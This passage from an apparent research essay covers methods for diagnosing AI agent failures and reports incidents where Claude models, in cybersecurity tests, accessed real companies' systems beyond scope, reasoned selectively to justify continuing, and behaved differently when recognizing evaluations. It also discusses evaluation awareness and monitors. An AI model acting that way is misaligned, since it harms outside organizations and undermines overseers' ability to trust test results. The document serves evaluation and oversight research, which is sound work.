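In a test of this kind, the software estimated 44 and 45 points for two steps and close to zero for a third, which had no influence. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers, so it is not yet known how well it works on real agents.

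### The case against reading causes off a log

Researchers usually read the log and name the cause of the failure, which takes much less work than rerunning the task. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading the log cannot support a causal claim such as "the agent failed because of something earlier in its history".

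When an agent fails late in a long task and the log is full of earlier slips, a reviewer might label the cause "accumulated errors". The log alone can't confirm this, because it would look the same if the task's difficulty had caused both the slips and the failure, or if the history's length had confused the agent. To test the label, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would restore the late state and continue the same agent with different versions of its history: the original, one with the slips corrected, and one of equal length filled with harmless text. If correcting the slips makes no difference, the label was wrong.

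Counting from logs can mislead. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 percent of the unsafe actions came from runs where a service's response had carried the malicious text. But 84.6 percent of the tasks had been built that way, so the figure probably reflects how the designers chose their tasks rather than a special tendency of agents to be fooled by such responses.

Tests with known answers support the argument. Wang and colleagues inserted a fault into each run and had a model read 1,354 logs of runs that then failed. For each log, the model listed about three possible kinds of fault on average. The list nearly always included the right kind, and the model's first choice was right 62 percent of the time. It named the exact step in only 36.9 percent of the logs. It almost always found corrupted tool arguments but never pinpointed a duplicated retry.

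Benchmarks that compare a diagnosis with a human's label can hide this weakness. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step matches the label 67 to 96 percent of the time. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

Their data also show a limit of looking for a decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent mostly gave up and handed the task back. Such a run has no decisive wrong action to find, though a counterfactual rerun can still repair it by supplying the missing action.

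Applying Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard to every failure would take a lot of resources. They allow a less demanding method if somebody has validated it against executed reruns, which seems sensible. They have not carried out their full design, so we still don't know how often log-based explanations of an agent's history are wrong. Their argument applies only to the causes of errors. A reviewer can establish from the log and the policy that an agent made a forbidden cancellation, and count it as an error, without knowing why it happened.

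### Checking that the restored state is the same

The reliability of a counterfactual rerun depends on how accurately the starting state is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored each one several times, and compared the copies with each other and with the original run as it continued. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent failed.

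The random number generator caused the disagreements. A computer draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the saved state didn't include the position in that sequence. Every copy started from the same wrong place, a flaw similar to the outage shared by Theodoro's two activity logs. Saving the position removed all the disagreements. The final result of the task never changed in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, so anyone who checked only the results would have thought the restoration was perfect.

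How faithful a replay looks depends heavily on what one compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) audited 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps. They reran each agent's recorded code without calling a model, once with the declared settings and once with the random number generator reset before every interaction, then repeated each version to confirm the results. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original.

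| What had to match | Declared settings | Controlled randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Controlling the randomness lets 26 more runs pass the strictest check, but only four more when the check compares just the database and the verdict. Most of the rejected replays differed from the originals only in the text of login tokens, the temporary codes that show a user is signed in. In the remaining four runs, the contents of the phone app's database differed.

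Liu and Lu point out that the looser check, which ignores the tokens, works only while the recorded code is fixed, since a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it. Even the strict check can miss a difference that affects later steps. One run had logged in 20 times, and both versions of its replay passed, although all the logins produced the same token in one version and each produced a new token in the other. Liu and Lu then added a few commands that signed out of the latest session and used the first token to create a playlist. This worked with separate tokens but failed with the shared token, because signing out had cancelled it.

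Nobody has shown how often hidden differences like this one change the result of a repair. Liu and Lu didn't measure repairs, and all their runs came from one old model in one version of AppWorld. An engineer can partly guard against the problem by comparing restored runs with the original as well as with each other, and by saving the state of everything the agent might use next.

### Outside services, irreversible acts and retired models

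Other people run some of the services an agent uses, and those services may respond differently in a rerun. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request because there had been too many, although it had answered that request in the original run. Software can supply the recorded responses up to the changed step. After that, the agent may request a page it didn't request in the original run, and the log won't contain a response.

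Rerunning a task is harder when its actions can't be undone. Scoring one diagnosis in the simulated office takes ten continuations, and in a real office the customer might get ten emails and several refunds. A company would need a copy of its systems that behaves like the original but sends no real money or messages. Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

The agent itself may also have changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a commercially hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable answers matched the original. A model they ran on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 answers. Four answers is a very small sample, and different answers are tolerable if the engineer runs enough continuations on the same model. However, companies update and retire hosted models, and a rerun with a successor measures that model rather than the original.

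*The Replay Gap* (2026) reports that when a different model took over early in a run, its first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases. An evaluator who scored the new model against the old log would be judging 92 to 97 percent of its later decisions in situations that never arose. A company that wants to investigate an error a year later therefore needs to keep the model as well as the log. It can do this itself if it holds the model's weights, but otherwise it depends on the vendor.

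### The failure has to be known already

The models that diagnosed the 62 runs afterwards started from the fact that each had failed. Nobody has a reason to investigate a run that everyone thinks went well, so an unobserved error must first be found some other way. Anthropic, for example, found real incidents by searching its logs before it resampled them in 2026.

Resampling could give some warning even when no failure is known. If an agent cancels a reservation in three continuations and refuses in two, somebody should review the case. But an agent that misreads the policy every time will cancel in all five and wrongly appear reliable.

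The new ending also needs a reference standard. The simulated office had a checker, and the coding projects had tests. Suppose the airline had only the AI judge from Im's experiment, which let forbidden changes through. An engineer replaces the forbidden cancellation with a correct refusal and runs five continuations from each version. If the judge passes all ten, the measured effect is 100% − 100% = 0, and the correct repair appears useless. If the judge instead fails just one refusal because the customer left unhappy, the repair appears harmful. And when the real outcome takes months to arrive, or never arrives, the rerun ends with no outcome to score.

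## Anthropic's 2026 search of its logs for unnoticed incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its logs for unnoticed cases where a model taking a cybersecurity test had gained unauthorized access to real systems outside the test. This was a retrospective case review like the one in the five Swiss hospitals, but much larger. Unlike a counterfactual rerun, it did not need a known failure to start from.

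The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test machines online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the tests, knew this before the review.

### From 141,006 runs to 481 million logs

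Anthropic began searching its logs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. They involved six runs, because four runs of one test had hit the same company. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organizations before it published its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

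Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant logs quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agent missed a set of logs from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed logs contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January, before the other three.

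Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs, including all logs from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as logs from training tasks, helper agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million logs, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

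The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run such a search, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. It adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

### What finding the same four again can show

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, because missing one would have shown Anthropic that something was wrong with the wider search. But four cases are too few to measure *sensitivity*, the share of real errors that a reviewer flags. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

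The four incidents are also not a random sample. Earlier searches had already found them, they all came from tests built by one partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like. If the earlier and later searches are treated as the two samples in the capture-recapture formula, the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which implies that no incidents were missed. This estimate assumes that an incident missed by one search was no harder than the others for the other search to find. But both searches looked for internet access and relied on AI models, so they were probably prone to missing some of the same incidents, much as Theodoro's two activity logs lost the same stretch of time.

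The January incident was missed because its log was not among those searched, not because a reviewer misread it. Widening the search made such misses less likely, but the first scan still excluded about 472 million logs from Claude's second-stage review. The log of an incident that left no recognizable sign of internet access would be among them.

Checking a random sample of the logs set aside would not help much, because serious incidents are rare. When a random sample of n logs contains no incidents, the upper 95 percent limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. If someone read 10,000 of these logs without missing anything and found no incidents, there could still be about 140,000 among the 472 million. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read more than a quarter of the logs.

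The result also depends on how severe an incident has to be to count. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including one type in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them US government sites, when it should not have. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the four incidents and found that they had done minimal harm, so they don't contradict the September result, which was only that the search found no others as severe.

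The four also exclude an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### From a faulty test to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models. The models had been working under false instructions, and their stated reasoning mostly described the internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic took that reasoning as evidence of what the models believed.

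Anthropic revised this view over the next six weeks. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still partly blamed the setup but also pointed to two problems in the models, which the September report examined in detail. One is biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

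One of its tests compared how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence during the incident and out of context. Anthropic showed the tool results from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time, and asked whether each result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as real. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1 percent as real.

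Some of that gap may be reasonable. The model in the run had been told it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt signs of a real connection, while the copies saw each result without that context. Anthropic also asked the copies the question directly, whereas the original model didn't address it in 27 percent of cases. The comparison shows that context made a large difference, but not how much of that difference was bias.

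Resampling gives stronger evidence because it tests the model's actions as well as its statements. Anthropic resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. Yet it acted outside the test in about 45 percent of continuations with or without the added evidence.

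A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet made the model give up its original route in every continuation, but in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

The same method found a different explanation for the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7. That model had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic edited the log in several ways and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's systems:

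| What Anthropic added to the log | Continuations in which the model went on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 percent |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67 percent |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23 percent |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0 percent |

More proof that the company was real made no clear difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. Most of the remaining 23 percent only read pages or data. A reviewer could easily have blamed both incidents on the models mistaking real systems for part of the exercise, and recommended clearer signs that the systems were real. That would probably not have helped with Opus 4.7. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can settle this kind of causal question by reading a log.

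Anthropic also tried to trace the biased reasoning to training. It did not find a definite root cause, but it found one probable contributor. It had left some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

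### The model that stopped

The third incident in the July report seemed the most encouraging, because an internal research model, the newest of the three, recognized that it was inside a real company's system and stopped on its own. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from isolated cases, but said the pattern was consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately. It also cited the stop as one reason for its "cautious optimism".

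Anthropic later resampled the model from the moment of recognition and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the continuations. It then repeated the test after changing the log or adding a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning.

| Change | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 percent |
| Company details made to look fictional | 0 percent |
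| Neutral sentence | 14 percent |
| Sentence saying the internet was simulated | 0 percent |
| Sentence saying the situation was real | 100 percent |

The model seems to have stopped because it realized the company was real, as its reasoning indicated. But that realization rarely led it to stop. Anyone who judged the model by its one real run would have thought it much safer than it was.

The model might still have backed off eventually. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of backing off, it would have done so within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, it might never have backed off. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

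Tests of newer models only partly support the optimism expressed in July. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But when Anthropic resampled from the point where the research model had backed off, Opus 5 never backed off and Mythos 5.1 did so only about 14 percent of the time. Neither newer model had written the earlier part of that log, so they might behave differently in their own runs.

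### How far to trust the reruns

Anthropic's reruns were cruder than those in Canale and Soulis's simulated office, where software restored the exact state and executed every action. Anthropic could not restore other companies' systems and could not reasonably attack them again. For continuations longer than one turn, a Claude model made up the tool results. Both these results and the text that Anthropic inserted into the logs may have differed from what a real system would return, and either could have made the model behave unnaturally.

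In the simulated version of the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their output correctly described the environment as fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates of harmful actions. The results therefore support the conclusion that Mythos 5 was worse than its successors more strongly than they support any estimate of how often these models would do harm in ordinary work.

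A rerun that starts halfway through also includes the model's earlier steps, and another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that such steps strongly affect what the model does next. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing in the log, but only 40 percent of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Some of the misbehavior in the reruns may therefore have occurred because the model was continuing earlier steps that a fresh run would not have had.

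AI judges classified most of the results. Staff read outputs the judges had flagged but could not check everything, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. If the judge missed half the cases in which the research model backed off, the true rate would be 11 percent instead of 5.5, still far below the 100 percent measured when an inserted sentence said the situation was real. This reasoning holds only if the judge makes similar mistakes in both conditions. The inserted sentence might influence the judge as well as the model, although that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

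Anthropic also used tools intended to interpret a model's internal activity. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

Despite its mistake in July, Anthropic still trusts stated reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is questionable when the issue is whether the model reports its reasons honestly. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when told its answer was private and 13 percent otherwise. A model's stated reasoning also misled one of the monitors Anthropic tested on the incident logs.

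### Sampling and hindsight

The Swiss doctors could use a random sample of 347 files because diagnostic errors were common. The July search found six runs in 141,006, and at that rate a random sample of 347 runs would have less than a 2 percent chance of including any of them.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that before July it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test logs after the fact. If it had sampled 10 percent of the 141,006 runs and the reviewer had made no mistakes, it would have had a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of the six runs, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding all three incidents.

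A search for rare cases gives a minimum count but no error rate. Anthropic knows of seven runs across the four incidents. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a rate with little meaning, because the total includes training tasks and helper logs from work in which such an incident may have been impossible. The rate also depends heavily on the situation. It was 9 in 43 in AISI's test, where AISI had deliberately turned on internet access.

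Hindsight affects both kinds of review. Anthropic's researchers knew the systems were real when they judged how well the models had read the evidence. In July the company said that cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. By September it described the evidence as considerable. It may have examined the logs more carefully, but hindsight may also have influenced its view. Showing each tool result to a separate copy of the model reduces this problem because the copy does not know how the run ended.

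### A company reviewing itself

Anthropic trained the models, ran the tests, designed the search and used its own models to review the logs. It had reasons to be thorough, but it also had an interest in how serious the incidents looked. It was willing to overturn its first diagnosis, and it published the full Mythos 5 log, which lets outsiders check at least one case. These are good signs, but they don't show how many incidents the search missed.

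An independent search like the US inspector general's study of hospitals would be better for that purpose. An outside team could search Anthropic's logs without knowing about the four incidents, then compare its findings with them. Even preparing for an outside review helped, since Anthropic found the missed logs while gathering material for METR.

AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of one case, the incident in AISI's tests, on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested, so a second reviewer can confirm what happened and still leave the cause unresolved.

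METR has agreed to independently investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The agreement gives METR access to logs from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

METR's other work on Anthropic shows why the terms of publication matter as well as access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the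 evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

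## Planted test cases and whether agents recognise them

When Anthropic searched its logs, reviewers had to work out afterwards whether each run had gone wrong. A company can avoid this by writing *planted cases*, tasks whose right answers it already knows, and slipping them into its agent's ordinary work. The closest equivalent in medicine is the standardized patient, an actor who visits a clinic with a scripted illness.

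### Why standardized patients are informative

When an actor follows a script, researchers know the right diagnosis. *Simulated patients and their reality* reports that researchers in India, before they used actors, had trouble judging the care of misdiagnosed patients because they did not know what those patients had needed. Even with a script, researchers have to decide how specific a diagnosis must be to count as correct. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors described symptoms of diabetes at clinics in rural China, and the doctors gave a diagnosis in 92 visits. They named diabetes in 74 of those visits but specified type 2 in only four.

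Standardised patients also let researchers present the same case to every clinician. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this without telling the providers, so differences between clinics can't be due to one having sicker patients. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) draws on 3,086 such visits in four countries. Keeping the actors who play these patients consistent takes work. For *Unannounced standardized patients* (2014), Zabar, Hanley and colleagues recruited at least four actors for each of four cases, trained each actor for seven hours and had them secretly record their visits.

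Finally, the clinician does not know that the visit is a test. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared 111 qualified internists, whom actors visited unannounced, with 59 fourth-year medical students who knew they were examining actors. The actors and cases were the same, yet the internists' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. Internists presumably know more than students, so Schwartz and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in testing method. That seems right, but the internists were also seeing patients in their own practices while the students were in a test center, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from knowing about the test.

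### Running one case hundreds of times

An engineer can run exact copies of a planted case as often as the budget allows. A doctor who met the same actor with the same complaint twice would become suspicious, but an agent that keeps no memory between runs cannot notice the repetition.

Running the same case repeatedly shows how often an agent gets it wrong. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) had AI agents write the same data-analysis tool ten times with one model as the programmer. Seven attempts produced a tool that passed every check. If an agent fails a case 8 percent of the time, 400 runs will usually give an estimated failure rate between about 5 and 11 percent.

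However, those 400 runs test only one case. Suppose an agent always mishandles 8 percent of tasks and never mishandles the rest. Any single case would show an error rate of 0 or 100 percent, however often the engineer ran it, while 400 different cases run once each would give roughly 8 percent. A company needs many cases to estimate the overall rate, and several runs of each to learn whether the errors are occasional or systematic.

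The engineer can also change one detail and keep everything else the same. For example, the customer might add that another employee has already promised the refund. If, over enough runs, the agent approves clearly more forbidden refunds with that sentence than without it, the sentence is the cause. This comparison is harder to make with an actor playing a patient, whose tone and mood will also differ a little on a second visit.

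### How often clinicians spot the actor

Most reported detection rates are low. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites three reports with rates of about 3 percent. Jessica King, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, found that health workers in Tanzania detected 5 percent of her actors. The rate was higher in rural places, where an outsider was more obvious.

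*Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (2004) reports a much higher detection rate. Kahan, Liu and colleagues sent actors playing problem drinkers to 56 doctors in training, who recognised them as actors in 45 of 104 visits. The doctors said they could tell because the actor didn't behave like a drinker or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients.

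These detection rates depend on how researchers count detections. King's team contacted the clinics after the visits, asked whether staff had suspected any recent patient, and checked the details. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* reported a detection rate of zero because no doctor had voiced a suspicion, so a doctor who guessed but said nothing would not have been counted. In *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), 48 of the 128 articles gave no information on detection.

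Kahan and colleagues found that doctors scored substantially higher when they had spotted the actor, even compared with the same doctor's other visit. Close questioning may explain part of this difference, since it raises a doctor's score and also makes the doctor more likely to notice a rehearsed story. Zabar and colleagues found no significant difference. About 22 percent of their trainee doctors reported detecting the actor, but most did so after the visit, often because colleagues had talked about it, and too late to affect the care they had given.

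### Whether models can tell a test from real work

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts of chats and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a set of 20 to bring out its ability, and asked them about each transcript. Most of the 20 questions asked more or less directly whether the transcript came from a test, but one asked whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone.

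The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones. All three have since released stronger models, which probably recognize tests at least as well.

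A model that recognizes a test when asked may not have considered the possibility while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises this objection to all such questioning. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources, and many of their tests were well-known benchmarks. Planted cases that closely imitate one company's customers may be harder to spot.

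In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller models whose weights are public. On 500 conversations, 24 of the models did better than chance at telling tests from real requests. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Several models were recognizing the format of a conversation rather than its purpose. When the prompts included tests that looked like casual chat and real requests that looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

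A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Yet when they gave the models an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model suspected a test. A company that counted only stated suspicions could easily conclude, like the telemedicine researchers, that its agents had almost never noticed a test.

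### Whether recognition changes what models do

An agent that recognises a planted case does not distort the measurement if it treats the case like any other task. The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise one.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. The models then mentioned being tested more often and showed much less bias. Since the added sentence was the only change, this experiment avoids the doubt about cause and effect in Kahan and colleagues' study.

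Nayan and colleagues found smaller and less clear effects. They gave one model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. It flatly refused 16.5 percent of the real versions and 10.7 percent of the hypothetical ones. However, it complied with both about equally often, because most of the drop in refusals was offset by a rise in ambiguous answers. A hypothetical task is also not quite the same as a test.

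They then gave 35 models harmful requests with four changes of framing, and the framing had a significant effect in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Since these opposite messages had almost the same effect, the models' belief that they are being tested cannot be the whole explanation for their good behaviour. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes them more careful.

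A model's ability to recognize tests is also a poor predictor of how much its behavior will change. Only one of the 15 correlations between Nayan and colleagues' measures was significant, and it linked better recognition with less resistance to framing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

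Agents that recognise a test can behave worse as well as better. An agent that would never attack a real company may attack one it correctly believes to be fictional, as the newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's simulation. The test would then overstate the danger.

A company can test its own agent by running each planted case twice, once after telling the agent that the case is a test and once without telling it. If the agent makes fewer errors when told, it is more careful when it knows about the test, and it was not already that careful in every unannounced run. If the number of errors stays the same, either recognising a test makes no difference or the agent had also recognised the unannounced cases.

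### What recognition does to an error rate

Suppose an agent works through 1,000 planted cases and recognizes half of them as tests. It makes 10 errors in the 500 cases it recognizes (2 percent) and 40 in the other 500 (8 percent), so the measured error rate is 5 percent. In ordinary work, where there are no tests to recognize, its error rate is 8 percent.

In general,

test rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

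where r is the share of planted cases that the agent recognizes, a is its error rate on those, and b is its error rate on the rest. The rate in ordinary work equals b only if the agent never mistakes real tasks for tests. If it wrongly suspects 20 percent of its real tasks and is equally careful with them, its true rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.8 percent.

One remedy is to discard the cases that the agent recognized. Researchers planned to do this in *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, where they asked pharmacists to telephone whenever they suspected that a patient was an actor. But this works only if the company learns of nearly every case the agent recognized. If the agent voices its suspicion in a tenth of those cases, the company will discard 50 cases containing about one error. That leaves 49 errors in 950 cases, or 5.2 percent,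 which is hardly any closer to 8 percent. Discarding cases can also distort the rate if the recognizable ones are unusually easy or hard.

Another remedy is to estimate a by announcing the test and then solve the equation for b:

b = (test rate − r × a) / (1 − r)

With a test rate of 5 percent and an announced rate of 2 percent, b is 5.75 percent if the agent recognized a fifth of the cases, 8 percent if it recognized half, and 12 percent if it recognized 70 percent. The company would therefore need a fairly accurate estimate of r. It cannot take r from EvalDetectBench, because an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that a model notices 89 percent of tests while it works.

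Effort is probably better spent making the cases more convincing. Kahan and colleagues advise matching the actor's role and behavior to the clinic's usual patients. The actors in Zabar and colleagues' study resembled the local population and had clinic cards and invented insurance details. A test case for an agent might similarly use a customer account with a believable history, and messages as untidy and incomplete as those of real customers. The company also has to keep the cases private, since a model trained on them might have learned the answers.

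### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Even if an agent cannot recognise a planted case, the case tests only for what its author thought of. For example, the people running Anthropic's tests did not know about the internet connection behind the company's incidents.

Even among the kinds of task a company does plant, the mix affects the measured error rate. Suppose 95 percent of refund requests are routine and the agent errs in 2 percent of them, while the other 5 percent are unusual and it errs in 30 percent of those. Its overall error rate is 3.4 percent. Test writers tend to find unusual requests more interesting, and if these make up half the planted cases, the test will give an error rate of 16 percent.

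The company can correct this by weighting the error rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of real work, but it has no error rate for kinds that nobody planted. Drawing the planted cases from a random sample of real requests reduces this problem, although somebody then has to establish the right answer to each one, a step that writing the cases from scratch avoids.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

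Researchers also plant errors in finished work to measure reviewers' sensitivity, the share of those errors that reviewers find. They include work without planted errors to measure *specificity*, the share of sound work that reviewers pass.

Zhou did both with the astronomy pipeline, in which AI agents write tools for analyzing data from an X-ray telescope. Each new tool goes through automatic checks and then a code review by another company's model. Zhou planted 65 defects, including invented values, a reversed sign and tests that could not fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and the reviewer rejected 46 of the other 47, so one defect got through.

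The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes in which Zhou had planted nothing. Rejecting code at random at that rate would still have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects. Zhou therefore had a model read the reviewer's reasons for the 46 rejections of changes with planted defects. The reviewer had named the planted defect in 44 of them, so it was clearly finding the defects and not just rejecting most changes.

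In most of the 40 false rejections, the reviewer identified a real weakness in the code or its tests, so most of these supposedly sound changes had flaws. Each false rejection still uses up a submission, and a tool gets only five by default. Three of the ten attempts described earlier failed when the agents ran out of submissions while the reviewer still had an objection.

Zhou tried eight models as reviewers. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 other changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most changes.

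The figure of 64 out of 65 is imprecise. When Zhou reran the benchmark with one of the automatic checks switched off, the reviewer rejected the defect it had previously passed. The reviewer also missed only one defect in 47, a sample small enough that its long-run miss rate on such defects could be as high as 11 percent.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found a much lower detection rate for a system that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. They made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, and planted six mistakes in each copy. The system, built on GPT-5, checked each copy three times and found an average of 60 percent of the 90 mistakes, including 67 percent of those in mathematics and 54 percent of those in cross-references. Newer models may do better.

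The detection rate was 98 percent for Zhou's reviewer and 60 percent here, but the models and the planted errors differ, so the gap doesn't show that code is easier to review than papers.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Applying these rates to real work assumes that natural errors are about as easy to find as planted ones. Bianchi and colleagues' data allow a partial check. They ran the system on 2,500 published papers, and 54 percent of the mistakes it reported were in mathematics, 31 percent in the text, 9 percent in tables and figures, and 5 percent in cross-references. Weighting the planted detection rates by this mix gives an overall rate of about 62 percent instead of 60, so the mix of categories hardly affects the overall rate.

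Differences within a category could matter much more. Authors and peer reviewers have presumably already removed many of the obvious mistakes from a published paper, so those that remain may be harder to find than freshly planted ones, which nobody has tried to catch.

A planted mistake may also conflict with the text around it, because whoever changed the formula left the rest of the paper alone. Natural mistakes are often consistent with the surrounding text. In one paper, the system found that the authors had described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as containing 30 million, and said they used the first 15 million. The two statements agree, so a reviewer could find the error only by knowing the dataset's real size.

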